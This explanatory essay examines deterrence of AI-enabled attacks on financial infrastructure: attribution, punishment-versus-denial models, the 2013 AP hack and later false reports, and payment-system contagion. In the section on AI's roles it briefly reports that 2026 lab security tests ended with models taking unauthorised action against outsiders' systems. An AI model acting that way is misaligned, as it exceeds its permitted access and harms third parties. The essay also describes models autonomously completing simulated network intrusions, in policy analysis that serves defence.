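# Deterring AI-enabled attacks on financial infrastructure when the attacker is uncertain

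## Financial infrastructure, attribution and the logic of deterrence

Financial infrastructure consists of the exchanges, payment systems, clearing houses, banks, data feeds and shared technology suppliers through which money and securities move. Criminals and some governments attack it for money, and other governments attack it to spy or do damage. An attack counts as AI-enabled when AI does a material part of the work, such as finding the flaw, running the intrusion, producing the false news or placing the trades.

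Governments try to prevent such attacks partly by deterrence, which the political scientist Joseph Nye defined in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) as making someone believe that they will lose more from an act than they can expect to gain. The classic objection, made by Lynn (2010), then US deputy secretary of defense, in *Defending a New Domain*, is that a missile comes with a return address and a computer virus usually does not. Identifying the attacker may take months or prove impossible, and a terrorist group may own nothing worth retaliating against. Lynn concluded that the United States would have to rely more on denying attackers any benefit than on retaliating.

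The dispute was still open fifteen years later. Hurel and Mott (2025), in *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World*, found it unclear whether Western deterrence efforts had made attacks on critical infrastructure less frequent or less severe. For finance, the question is whether a threat of punishment can still prevent an attack when AI does much of the work and the victim may take days or years to learn who was behind it.

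### What an attacker can reach

An ordinary share purchase uses most of the system. The buyer's order goes to an exchange, where software matches it with a seller's. A clearing house, or central counterparty, then becomes the seller to the buyer and the buyer to the seller, so neither has to worry about the other going bust. Finally, at settlement, cash moves through a payment system and a central securities depository records the new owner. The prices and headlines that prompted the purchase came through data feeds and news services.

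*Principles for financial market infrastructures* (2012), issued by CPSS, a committee of central banks, and IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, sets standards for payment systems, depositories, settlement systems, central counterparties and trade repositories, which are databases of completed trades. It does not cover exchanges, banks, newswires or software companies, but an attacker has no reason to avoid them.

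The software companies may matter most. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, pointed out in a July 2026 bulletin that banks and payment systems depend on long chains of proprietary and open-source software and on outside suppliers. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund note, see the main danger in this dependence. If many firms run the same component, one flaw exposes all of them, and AI shortens the time an attacker needs to find the flaw and use it everywhere.

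### Four kinds of attack

**Theft** takes money or something the thief can sell. In November 2026 India's computer emergency agency, CERT-In, warned that attackers were using AI to abuse trusted business workflows and trigger unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

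**Disruption** stops a service. In 2012 and 2013 denial-of-service attacks flooded US financial institutions with junk traffic until customers could not get through. Nye writes that some analysts blame Iran and see the attacks as revenge for Stuxnet, the malicious program that wrecked more than 1,000 Iranian centrifuges and that many people attribute to the United States and Israel.

An **integrity attack** alters records or data so that nobody can trust the balances, trades or prices. A bank knows within minutes that its website is down, and its books are still intact, but it may not notice that an intruder has been editing those books. Once it does, it must work out which entries are false and when the editing began, and its backups may contain the same errors. Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (2016), notes that, apart from routine inspections, nobody investigates until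 somebody notices a clue, which can be long after the event.

**False information**, such as a forged announcement or a deepfake (a synthetic video or recording) of a chief executive, can mislead people and programs without tampering with any financial system. Adrian and colleagues worry that a coordinated campaign of this kind could amplify volatility and herd behaviour in a market already under stress. Engineers would also have little to find, because a trading system that sells on bad news is working as designed.

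One attack can combine several of these. A thief may impersonate a finance director to get a payment approved, and an extortionist may disrupt a bank until it pays.

### Three roles for AI

A person can use AI as a tool to draft phishing emails or search code for weaknesses, while still picking the target and deciding what to do next. The Indian payment frauds appear to be of this kind.

An AI agent can also carry out a chain of steps with little supervision. Adrian and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network with no human help, a result that the UK's AI Security Institute confirmed. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, reported that security tests in 2026 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK institute ended with models taking unauthorised action against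 outsiders' systems. If no person chose the target, the threat of punishment has to fall on whoever started the agent or whoever failed to contain it.

Finally, the AI may be the target of the attack. Trading programs act on prices and headlines faster than any person could check them, and in 2013 a false tweet from the Associated Press's hijacked account sent US share prices down within minutes. The attacker in such a case may need no AI, because the victims' own automated systems place the trades.

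### Punishment and denial

Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that outweighs the attacker's gain, while deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to succeed or be worthwhile. Nuclear-age strategists came to think mainly of punishment because, as Nye explains, no one could mount an effective defence against nuclear attack. Denial has a large advantage online because the defender does not need to know who the attacker is.

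For punishment to work, the attacker has to expect that the chance of being correctly identified and punished, times the cost of that punishment, exceeds the gain:

*p* × *C* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance of punishment, *C* its cost to the attacker and *G* the gain from the attack. Suppose a gang expects $20 million from a theft and would count prison and the loss of its assets as a $100 million loss. The threat works only if *p* is above one in five. If investigators name the right gang half the time, and the authorities manage to punish a quarter of the gangs they name, *p* is one in eight, so the threat fails even though the punishment is five times the gain. At those odds, the authorities would need a punishment that the gang counted as a loss of more than $160 million.

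Denial changes the other side of the inequality. Let *s* be the attack's chance of success and *k* what it costs to mount. The condition becomes:

*p* × *C* > *s* × *G* − *k*

If better defences cut the gang's chance of success to one in ten and the attempt costs $500,000, the expected gain falls from $20 million to $1.5 million. A one-in-eight chance of punishment, which was too low to deter the gang before, is now more than enough, provided that a failed attempt carries the same risk of punishment as a successful one. If the expected proceeds (*s* × *G*) fall below the cost of the attempt (*k*), no threat is necessary.

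AI pushes the wrong way on both new terms. According to BIS's *When machines attack* (2026), the most advanced models reduce the expertise, time and resources that a sophisticated attack requires, and they raise the likelihood of a breach. In the inequality, *k* falls and *s* rises, so the same threat deters less than it used to. (Defenders have these models too, which may pull *s* back down.)

Every term in the inequality is the attacker's estimate. A government's excellent investigators do not deter hackers who think they are poor. Lin bases the case for deterrence on the fact that even poor investigators can deter, because an attacker can never be sure that its disguise has worked. Nye also treats attribution as a matter of degree, so imperfect identification weakens the threat of punishment without removing it. Formal models of uncertain attribution add a risk that the inequality omits,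 which is that the victim may punish the wrong party. Someone who expects to be blamed whether or not they attack has less reason to hold back.

The main disagreement in this literature is whether denial or punishment deserves more weight. *Deterrence by Denial in Cyberspace* (2021), an article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, sides with Lynn and argues that punishment, an approach carried over from nuclear theory, is a poor fit. Siebens and Pytlak (2025), in *Beyond Denial*, reply that attacks have continued despite better defences, so governments must also be willing to impose costs. However, their conditions for this to work are demanding. The attacker must expect to be caught and must believe that the other side has both the means and the will to punish.

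### Machine, operator, sponsor

Attribution means working out who is responsible for an attack. Lin distinguishes between attributing an attack to the machine it came from, to the operator at the keyboard, and to the sponsor, the party ultimately responsible, such as a government or a gang.

Lin's invented example shows how far apart the machine, its operator and the party ultimately responsible for an intrusion can be. An intruder takes over a Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to Karen, who is 84 and knows nothing about it, but it was routed there from a computer in Greece used by George. George is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group, whose boss is a close friend of a senior officer in Russia's security service. Over dinner two weeks earlier, the officer had complained to the boss about activity at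 the San Francisco facility, but neither man mentioned hacking.

Investigators can trace the attack to Karen's machine with server logs and a subpoena to her internet provider. Tying it to George takes other evidence, because anyone could have been at that keyboard in Greece or stolen his password. Lin's example of such evidence is a question about security at the San Francisco site that George posted in a private Chinese forum eight days before the attack. The last step, deciding whether to hold Russia responsible for a remark at dinner, is a political and legal judgement that computer forensics alone cannot settle.

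Investigators do not always follow these steps in order. In 2013 the security company Mandiant exposed a spying group it called APT1. Mandiant traced much of the group's traffic to Shanghai internet addresses and found keyboards set to simplified Chinese. According to Lin, the company never established the operators' real names with any certainty, but it had high confidence that the group belonged to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army.

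How much a government needs to know about an attacker depends on how it wants to respond. It can block an attack by identifying only the machine used, but prosecutors need to identify a person to indict. Sanctions against a state depend on identifying it as the sponsor, and the evidence for that is usually the most open to dispute.

### Seconds and years

Prices react to news in seconds, and intruders also move quickly. Adrian and colleagues cite figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that attackers in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to spread from the first computer they entered to others on the network. Proving who was responsible takes longer, because attackers route their traffic through several countries, work through proxies and plant false flags, which are clues that point to someone else.

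After someone stole the addresses of 76 million JPMorgan Chase customers, early opinion widely blamed Russia. By 2015, Nye writes, the US Justice Department had identified the culprits as a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American. A government that had retaliated against Russia in the first weeks would have punished the wrong party.

Waiting also has drawbacks. A penalty imposed three years later matters less to the attacker, who may have spent the money by then, and does nothing for the traders who sold in the panic. Even a government that is sure who attacked may struggle to show its evidence. After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, US officials blamed North Korea but at first held back how they knew, and many technical experts doubted them. The doubts eased only after a leak suggested that American spies had access to North Korean networks, which exposed a valuable source.

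### Why one threat will not suit every attacker

*Rival states* such as Russia and China may want leverage or intelligence more than cash. They have a great deal to lose, and they would lose some of it even if nobody retaliated. According to Nye, the Chinese army urged Beijing in 2009 to sell part of its dollar holdings to punish Washington for arming Taiwan. China's central bank objected that the sale would cost China dearly, and the government sided with the bank. Nye calls this restraint entanglement. Rival states can also hit back, which makes their victims careful about punishing them, and their best hackers will get through most defences.

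*Sanctioned states that steal for revenue* are harder to deter by threatening punishment. North Korea, the usual example, trades little with the rest of the world, so a market crash elsewhere hurts it less and further sanctions have less left to restrict. Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, said he worried less about catastrophic attacks by China than about attacks from lesser states that "have nothing to lose". Preventing such a state from spending the money it steals may work better than any threat.

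*Criminals* respond to risk and effort. Police can arrest them and seize their money, at least where the local government cooperates, and stronger defences can push them towards easier targets. As with burglary, deterrence can be useful even if it doesn't prevent every attack.

*Politically motivated hackers* often want attention. Some announce what they did, which settles attribution, but public exposure, which harms a government, is part of the reward for them.

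*Market manipulators* bet on a price and then move it by spreading a false report or breaking something. Placing the bet may leave a brokerage record that identifies them when the computer evidence cannot. They are threatened by securities law, which would do little to deter a foreign army.

Siebens and Pytlak advise governments to start by deciding which behaviour they want to deter, and think a government that answers "everything" has all but failed already. But attackers borrow one another's identities, which makes it hard to direct a threat at the right one. In 2016 a self-described Romanian blogger called Guccifer 2.0 released emails from the US Democratic Party, and Nye judges that the blogger was probably a front for Russian intelligence. If he is right, a threat tailored to a lone Romanian hacker would not have deterred the people responsible.

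## How a false report or a broken system moves markets

The best-documented case of a false report moving a market began with a stolen password at the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, on 23 April 2013. Prices fell and recovered within about ten minutes. The criminal case was still open five years later.

### Ten minutes in April 2013

Hackers had already tried repeatedly to steal AP journalists' passwords, according to Reuters. On the day of the hack, they sent AP staff a phishing email, a message that tricks its reader into giving a password away. In a tweet that Nextgov reproduced in *Hacked AP Twitter feed purporting White House explosions implodes financial markets* (2013), AP reporter Mike Baker called the email "impressively disguised" and said the hack came less than an hour later. The AP's security staff learned of the email shortly before the hack, but too late to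 stop it, iMediaEthics reported. An FBI affidavit, *Syrian Electronic Army*, describes how the group behind the hack usually worked. Its emails linked to a copy of a familiar website that asked for a username and password, so one employee's mistake was enough to give the group access.

At 1:07:50 p.m., according to Fortune, the AP's Twitter account posted "Breaking: Two Explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured". The account had nearly 2 million followers, and the tweet also appeared on Bloomberg terminals, which professional traders use. A careful reader might have doubted the tweet because it used Obama's first name. Emmett Kilduff, who ran an analytics firm, pointed out in Carrier Management (2013) that the AP writes "President Obama" or "Obama".

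Fortune described services that score individual words in a news story as good or bad and feed the scores to trading programs, which add them up. Rich Brown ran such a service at Thomson Reuters, though his did not include Twitter. He told the AP that "explosions" or "Obama" alone would not have set off any selling, but that no program could have missed them next to "White House". Dawn ran the AP's report as *How a phony tweet and computer trades sank stocks*.

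Prices fell for about two minutes. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, dropped 143 points, or 1%, from 14,697 to 14,554. The broader S&P 500 fell from about 1,578 to 1,563.03 (Wang, Kisling and Lam, 2013, *Fake Tweet Erasing $136 Billion Shows Markets Need Humans*). Oil fell too, while gold, the dollar and US government bonds rose as investors looked for safety. According to Carrier Management, two reactions made the fall worse. Many investors leave stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if a price drops to a set level, so the first sales triggered others. Firms that normally stand ready to buy also withdrew their bids, so sellers had to accept lower prices.

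Nobody has settled whether people or programs sold first. Joe Saluzzi, a trader and critic of high-speed trading, thought programs might have sold in response to the tweet itself. Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, told Fortune that the first high-speed firms reacted 15 seconds after the tweet. Most trading programs respond to data within milliseconds, so he thought people had sold first and the programs had followed. Hunsader's timing is the best evidence, but it isn't conclusive. The firms keep their programs secret, and *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash*, an article in *Theory, Culture & Society*, argues that this secrecy and the speed of the event make it hard to establish what caused what.

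At 1:10:02, the AP writer Sam Hananel asked Twitter users to ignore the report. Four seconds later, Evan McMorris-Santoro, a White House correspondent, wrote from the building's basement that the account seemed to have been hacked. Baldauf and Mollner (2016), in *Fast Traders Make a Quick Buck*, treat these two messages as the first definite confirmation of a hoax. Dataminr, a company that scans Twitter for investors, sent its own warning at 1:11, when prices were already rising. The Dow had recovered all its losses by 1:18, and the S&P 500 ended the day up 1%.

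Estimates of the value that the S&P 500 briefly lost differ. Reuters reported $136.5 billion, which became the usual figure, while WatersTechnology's *Post 'Hash Crash,' Social Media Traders Experience Trust Issues* gave $121 billion and Carrier Management about $140 billion. The AP wrote that investors had sold $134 billion of stock, which is probably a slip. The other figures measure the fall in the value of all the shares in the index, most of which nobody sold. Modest selling can reduce an index's value by billions because the latest price applies to every share. Newsday (2013) reported that the S&P 500 fell and recovered in about five seconds. That cannot be right, because in Baldauf and Mollner's data from Toronto a fund that tracks the index took just over two minutes to fall 0.95%.

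### Why prices came back, and who lost money anyway

Shares fell because traders thought something terrible had happened in Washington, and they recovered because it hadn't. Anyone with a contact near the White House could check. Wang and colleagues reported that Jonathan Corpina, a trader on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, phoned a client who worked two blocks from the White House and was looking at the building. The client could see nothing wrong.

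The hackers also left financial infrastructure alone. Exchanges, clearing houses and payment systems kept working, so anyone who noticed that shares were suddenly cheap could buy them. The fall was too small to trigger the automatic trading halts for individual stocks.

Some investors lost money even though the index recovered. Someone who sold $1 million of an S&P 500 fund at the bottom got about $9,500 less than they would have a few minutes earlier, and the buyer gained that amount once the price rose again. Stop-loss orders triggered some of the sales automatically. Rick Fier, who directed share trading at Conifer Securities, told Bloomberg that he had bought as prices fell. Hunsader thought the losses were small and spread widely among mutual funds and other slow traders, and called them "paper cuts".

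Baldauf and Mollner measured how much speed helped brokerages provide liquidity, which means posting prices at which they are willing to buy or sell and waiting for someone to accept. They used Toronto Stock Exchange records, which identify the brokerages on each side of most trades, and ranked the brokerages by how quickly they had reacted to price changes that morning. When the tweet appeared, every posted offer to buy became too high. Faster firms cancelled their offers in time, while slower ones bought at the old price. In the minutes that followed, a faster brokerage earned 79 Canadian cents a second more from providing liquidity than a slower one, relative to what each had earned before.

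Baldauf and Mollner calculated these losses by valuing every trade at 1:10 p.m. prices, just before the correction, so they aren't quite the final losses. They chose that time because they wanted to know how markets treat slow firms when news is real. A slow firm that paid too much for shares at 1:08 and kept them would have recovered its money by 1:18. The lasting losses fell on people who sold near the bottom and didn't buy back.

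### The case against the Syrian Electronic Army

The Syrian Electronic Army, a hacker group that supported President Bashar al-Assad, claimed responsibility on its Twitter feed the same day. At least one other group also claimed responsibility, according to KQED's *How a Phony Tweet Moved the Markets*, so a claim alone was weak evidence of who was responsible.

Prosecutors in Virginia filed criminal complaints against members of the group under seal, some of the papers as early as June 2014, according to Courthouse News. The complaints, which a judge unsealed in March 2016, accused Ahmad Umar Agha, 22, known online as "The Pro", and Firas Dardar, 27, known as "The Shadow", of offences that included a hoax about a terrorist attack. The FBI believed both men were in Syria, added them to its Cyber Most Wanted list and offered $100,000 for information leading to their arrest. The Justice Department's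 *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* attributed the tweet only to "a member of the conspiracy". It also described the group as working in support of the Syrian government, which is a weaker claim than working on its orders.

A third man, Peter Romar, did reach an American court, but for a different crime. Romar, a Syrian living in Germany, helped pass on the proceeds of an extortion scheme in which Dardar demanded more than $500,000 from 14 victims. According to the FBI affidavit, The Pro introduced Romar to Dardar on 28 April 2013, five days after the tweet. Germany extradited Romar in 2016, and he pleaded guilty that September, as the Justice Department announced in *Syrian Man Affiliated with Syrian Electronic Army Pleads Guilty*. A judge sentenced him to time served.

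On 17 May 2018 a grand jury indicted Agha and Dardar, who were still at large, on 11 counts of conspiracy and aggravated identity theft. The Washington Times (2018) explained that the five-year limit for prosecuting some of the crimes was about to run out and that an indictment allowed the case to continue. The most serious charge, conspiracy to commit wire fraud, carries up to 20 years in prison.

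None of the charges concerned share prices, and prosecutors did not accuse the men of betting on the fall. The tweet may have had nothing to do with money. KQED quoted Hugh Thompson, who organised the RSA security conference, warning that the episode had shown criminals how they could profit from such a hack. The gain (*G* in the inequality) would have been large for an attacker who traded on the fall, because shares moved 1% in a known direction at a time the attacker chose.

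### Three later false reports

On 22 May 2023 a picture of black smoke rising near the Pentagon appeared on Facebook and spread to Twitter. The Russian state broadcaster RT and an account posing as Bloomberg were among those that shared it there, according to Hurst (2023), in *How a fake image of a Pentagon explosion shared on Twitter*. Experts thought the image showed signs of being AI-generated. The S&P 500 fell about 0.3% and rebounded once the hoax came to light, according to *Fake AI Photo of Pentagon Blast Went Viral, Tripped Stocks* (Bloomberg Law, 2023), which said this was possibly the first time an AI-generated image had moved the market.

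PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Image of Pentagon Explosion Caused Markets to Dip* (2023) repeated a claim that the index had dropped 30 points and caused a $500 billion swing. With the index near 4,200, 30 points would have been about 0.7%, more than twice the fall that Bloomberg reported. The fact-checking site Snopes said only that the picture may have caused the dip, which is fair caution because shares often move by 0.3% for no obvious reason. The New Arab reported that AFP had traced the earliest tweet it could find to an account that promoted the QAnon conspiracy theory. But nobody knew who had made the image, and it isn't clear that its maker was thinking about shares.

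On 9 January 2024, hackers used the X account of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, to announce falsely that it had approved the first exchange-traded funds holding bitcoin. They had gained access through a SIM swap, in which someone persuades a phone company to move a victim's number to a new SIM card. Eric Council Jr., of Alabama, printed a false identity card, impersonated a person with access to the SEC account, and collected the login codes sent to that person's phone. Bitcoin rose from about $46,730 to just under $48,000, then fell to around $45,200 after the SEC's denial, according to Fortune (2025). That was about 3% below the starting price, even though the SEC approved the funds the next day. In May 2025 a judge sentenced Council to 14 months in prison, and he had to forfeit $50,000, according to The Record's *Hack of SEC social media account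 earns 14-month prison sentence*. The Justice Department's *Alabama Man Sentenced to 14 Months* does not mention AI.

The largest swing involved no hacker. At about 8:30 a.m. on 7 April 2025, with shares already falling because of President Trump's new tariffs, a Fox News interviewer asked the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett replied that the president would decide what the president would decide. Michigan Public's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs* (2025) reports that at 10:11 an X account called Hammer Capital, with about 1,100 followers, posted that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. A minute later traders were cheering on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange. An account with more than 850,000 followers repeated the claim, then the business channel CNBC put it on screen, and Reuters published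 it, citing CNBC.

After a false headline about a tariff pause, the Dow went from a loss of about 1,700 points to a gain of more than 800, then fell back to a loss of 629 after the White House called the story false (Jones, 2025, *How a false headline about a tariff 'pause'*). US shares gained and then lost about $2.4 trillion. PolitiFact found that CNBC corrected itself on air within about 20 minutes. The rumour may have been circulating privately before anyone posted it, since Dow Jones Market Data counted the swing from 10:08, three minutes before the first post that reporters could find, and whoever ran Hammer Capital said that the information had come from "trading desks".

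| Date | Did anyone hack an account? | Role of AI | Largest reported move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2013 | Yes, the AP's | None in the hack, though automated traders joined the selling | S&P 500 down about 1% ($136.5 billion) |
| 22 May 2023 | No | Probably produced the image | S&P 500 down about 0.3% |
| 9 January 2024 | Yes, the SEC's | None reported | Bitcoin up nearly 3%, then down nearly 6% |
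| 7 April 2025 | No | None reported | US shares up about $2.4 trillion, then down again |

The Pentagon picture, the one case that probably involved AI, moved prices least. A convincing fake was easy to make even without AI. The 2013 hackers needed only 12 words, but they had to publish them under the AP's name. The Pentagon picture came from accounts that few professional traders would trust, and firefighters could deny it as quickly as reporters had denied the White House explosions. In 2025 the rumour was plausible, nervous investors badly wanted it to be true, and only a few people around the president could deny it.

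The size of a market swing is therefore weak evidence of whether anyone attacked. The evidence suggests that a garbled interview caused the market to gain and lose $2.4 trillion in ten minutes, in which case there was nobody to deter. An official watching at the time might still reasonably have suspected a foreign operation.

### How harm outlasts the news

The financial system can usually recover from a false headline, because payments still go through and the records are still right. An attack on payments or records can do damage that a correction won't undo.

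Payment outages spread because banks don't keep enough cash to make all of a day's payments at once. They rely on incoming payments to fund outgoing ones. If one large bank suddenly stops paying, the banks expecting its money may run short and delay their own payments, which leaves the banks they owe short as well, even if all of these banks are solvent.

After an integrity attack, a bank cannot safely pay anybody until it has found the false entries. The Wall Street Journal's *New York Fed Paper Warns a Cyberattack on Banks Could Cause Major* (2020) quotes a warning from three economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that reconciling the records would be "an unprecedented task" if an attack compromised the integrity of banks' systems. Until that work was finished, even a healthy bank could not prove its financial health.

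A bank that doesn't know which others have been hit has good reason to hold on to its cash, and so does every other bank. Short-term lenders may stop renewing their loans, and depositors may take their money out. To pay them, the bank sells assets quickly for less than they are worth, and those losses are real even if the fear that caused them was exaggerated. A cyberattack would be a new kind of trigger for a crisis, but it would act on existing weaknesses in the financial system. Brookings notes that the triggers of past crises often seemed insignificant, which is why economists who study financial stability spend less time on triggers than on the weaknesses that let trouble spread.

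### The New York Fed's simulated attack

No cyberattack has yet set off a chain like this in a major financial system, so estimates of how far it would go come from models. The best-known estimate is in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System* (2020) by Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, the New York Fed economists who gave the warning about reconciling records. In what they call a "pre-mortem", they assume that an attack has succeeded and work out what follows.

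The economists used Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments between banks. In their main scenario, one of the five most active US banks cannot send payments for a day but still receives them. They then calculate how much the other banks would have left in reserves, the money banks hold at the Federal Reserve, at the end of the day. They count a bank as impaired if its reserves have fallen far below their usual level.

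On average, the attack impaired 38% of the network, excluding the bank that the attackers hit. The journal version, *Cyber risk and the US financial system* (2022), gives 31%, which is the better figure because it is more recent. The damage was much greater on some days.

Those figures assume that the other banks keep making payments as normal. If they hoard cash instead, the missed payments total more than 2.5 times daily GDP. With US output then a little over $20 trillion a year, that is about $140 billion, close to what the S&P 500 lost for a few minutes in 2013. But the 2013 loss was a fall in the price of shares, most of which nobody was trying to sell, whereas people and companies were counting on these payments.

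The economists also worked backwards from a badly impaired network to find which attacks could have caused it. Interrupting several banks at once was enough, even if each had less than $10 billion in assets. Small banks that buy software from the same supplier could all be interrupted at once, so protecting only the five biggest banks would not be enough.

The model assumes a successful attack, so it does not estimate how likely one is. It also covers a single payments network, so the effects of a run by ordinary depositors or a fall in share prices would come on top of the headline figures. In the main scenario, the bank cannot send money but its records are intact. The paper warns about altered records, which are the harder case, but does not estimate their effects in the same way. However, the Federal Reserve could lend to banks that ran short, which should reduce the damage.

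Outsiders would struggle to check the results because the work depends on data about individual banks and payments, which according to Money and Banking is not normally public. In *Systemic Cyber Risk*, Baker and Lee (2026) have since built an index of the whole system's vulnerability from data on thousands of financial institutions and technology firms. The index includes the suppliers that a payments model mostly misses.

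### What makes a shock last

People could immediately check the claim in the 2013 tweet, and selling could not make it true. A false rumour that a bank is failing is harder to check, because outsiders can't see the bank's books, and the bank may fail if enough depositors believe the rumour and withdraw their money. A denial also helps less than it did in 2013, because a bank that really was failing would deny it too.

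When the damage is real, the harm depends on whether repairs finish before anyone has to do something irreversible. A company that gets its money at six in the evening instead of noon probably loses nothing. If the money is three days late, the company may have missed its payroll or sold investments at a bad price, and restarting the payment system will not reverse that. The investors whose stop-loss orders went off in 2013 had the same problem on a small scale. An integrity attack makes a long delay more likely.

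*When It Rains, It Pours*, a later New York Fed study, found that a cyberattack could do systematically more damage when financial conditions were already strained. At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, payments became more concentrated and banks were shorter of cash during the day, which raised the system's vulnerability by about 50% compared with the rest of 2020. Unlike a storm or a power failure, an attacker can wait for such a period, and could then cause the same harm with a smaller attack.

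## What AI changes for the attacker

Any attacker could always wait for a bad week in the markets, but far fewer had the skill and time to break into several banks during it. AI reduces how much of both an attacker needs. A threat of punishment works only if the expected punishment (*p* × *C*) exceeds the expected gain (*s* × *G* − *k*). AI affects nearly every term, though not always in the attacker's favour.

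### Cost, skill and speed

Only a few specialists used to be able to find a flaw in well-tested software and turn it into a working attack. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could do this with little help, and withheld it from public release for that reason. Adrian and colleagues report that it scored 84% on a test of attacking the Firefox web browser, compared with 15.2% for the previous best model. Mythos Preview also found thousands of serious flaws, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

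The model's ability to break into computer systems came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. Anthropic had not trained it for this, so other companies' models were likely to acquire the ability too. By July, the governor of the Bank of England had told the chair of the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made a similar jump (Bailey, 2026, *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*).

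The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. According to its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), models released at the end of 2025 completed on average 34% of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a corporate network. The full attack would take a person about 20 hours. A few months later, the newest models could finish it on the same budget.

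AI reduces the labour an attack requires, which lowers the cost of trying (*k*). It also reduces the skill required, so people who previously could not break into a bank now have to be deterred. The IMF's *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Mythos could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser, even when non-experts were using it. These newcomers will probably cover their tracks badly, which makes each easier to catch than a professional, but the police will have more attackers to catch.

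Speed mainly raises the chance of success (*s*) because it gives defenders less time. People who find a software flaw usually tell its maker first and often wait up to 90 days before publishing it. Building a working attack then used to take more time, which banks used to install the fix. The ESRB reports that the best models can shrink the whole interval to less than a day. Publishing a fix also shows attackers what was broken, so every firm that has not yet installed it is briefly more exposed than before. Banks cannot install every fix immediately because they have to test changes to critical systems first, which their regulators require.

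Intruders also move faster once they are inside. CrowdStrike found that criminal intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first compromised machine to another, 65% faster than the year before. It also counted 89% more activity by attackers using AI. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attackers, and some of that rise may come from the company detecting AI use better, but the faster movement is harder to dismiss.

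### Many targets at once

The larger change is in the number of targets. Suppose an attacker spends *F* on finding a flaw and *c* on using it against each of *n* banks. The threat of punishment works if:

*p* × *C* > *n* × (*s* × *G* − *c*) − *F*

The gang described earlier hopes for $20 million from a bank, has a one-in-ten chance of success and spends $500,000 on the attempt. Its expected gain is $1.5 million, so a one-in-eight chance of a $100 million punishment, an expected loss of $12.5 million, is more than enough to deter it. Suppose instead that $450,000 of the cost goes on finding the flaw and only $50,000 on using it, and that other banks have the same flaw. The expected gain from attacking six banks is $11.25 million, and the threat still deters the gang. With seven banks the gain is $13.2 million and the threat no longer deters it, although every bank is as well defended as before.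 With 20 it is more than $38 million.

This assumes that attacking more banks does not make the gang easier to catch. If each attempt carried an independent one-in-eight risk of being caught, a gang that attacked 20 banks would face a 93% chance of being caught at least once, and the threat of punishment would deter it again. More victims also give investigators more evidence. But the risk hardly grows if the gang is safe for a reason that applies to every attack, such as living in a country that will not arrest its members.

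Through the same shared software, many small breaches can add up to one systemic event, meaning one that impairs the financial system and not just some of its members. If 20 banks each have a one-in-ten chance of a breach and their weaknesses are unrelated, the average is two breaches, and the chance that ten or more banks are breached together is about one in 140,000. If all 20 share a single flaw that the attacker has a one-in-ten chance of finding, the average is still two, but there is a one-in-ten chance that all 20 are breached on the same day. According to the ESRB, the system has coped because attacks rarely succeeded and seldom overlapped.

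Several breaches could disrupt payments together even if none is serious on its own. A bank that discovers an intruder may disconnect its systems while it checks them. If 20 banks did so on one afternoon, the situation would resemble an attack simulated by New York Fed economists, which interrupted several small banks at once. The thieves may not want this, since they need working payment systems to move the money.

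Repairs can cause the same trouble without any attacker. Bailey told the committee chair that a surge in newly discovered flaws could itself become a systemic risk, because firms would have to change critical systems faster and more often, and would make mistakes. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, costing the 500 largest US companies alone an estimated total of more than $5 billion. When several banks' systems fail at once, officials will have to determine whether it was an attack before they try to identify the attacker.

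### Voices, faces and headlines

AI also makes deception cheaper and more convincing. Adrian and colleagues list deepfakes, phishing emails tailored to the recipient, invented market stories and synthetic identities (fictitious customers assembled from real and made-up details).

Better fakes help most when the victim has little other evidence. A clerk who gets a call that seems to be from the finance director may have only the voice to judge by, and one clerk's mistake is enough to release the money. In a stock market, thousands of people have a reason to check, and even a perfect fake needs to be posted by a trusted account, as the AP and Pentagon hoaxes showed. AI can help an attacker steal such an account, for example by writing a more convincing phishing email.

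When a rumour is about a bank, the number of posts may matter more than how polished they are, because many depositors will take other people's alarm as evidence. AI can fake that alarm with thousands of accounts that seem to belong to separate worried customers.

According to Atlantic Council's *Agentic AI opens the door to weaponizing financial systems*, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center attributed $893 million in losses to schemes that used AI, and the FBI thinks the true figure is almost certainly higher. The centre takes complaints from people and businesses of every kind, so the figure measures how well AI works for fraudsters, not how often they get into banks.

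### What the official bodies concluded in 2026

Financial authorities published a series of warnings between May and November 2026, and they mostly agree. IMF staff expect AI to strengthen known kinds of attack more than to create new ones. Like BIS economists, they worry most about firms that share software or suppliers. They think extreme losses could leave banks short of funding and raise doubts about their solvency.

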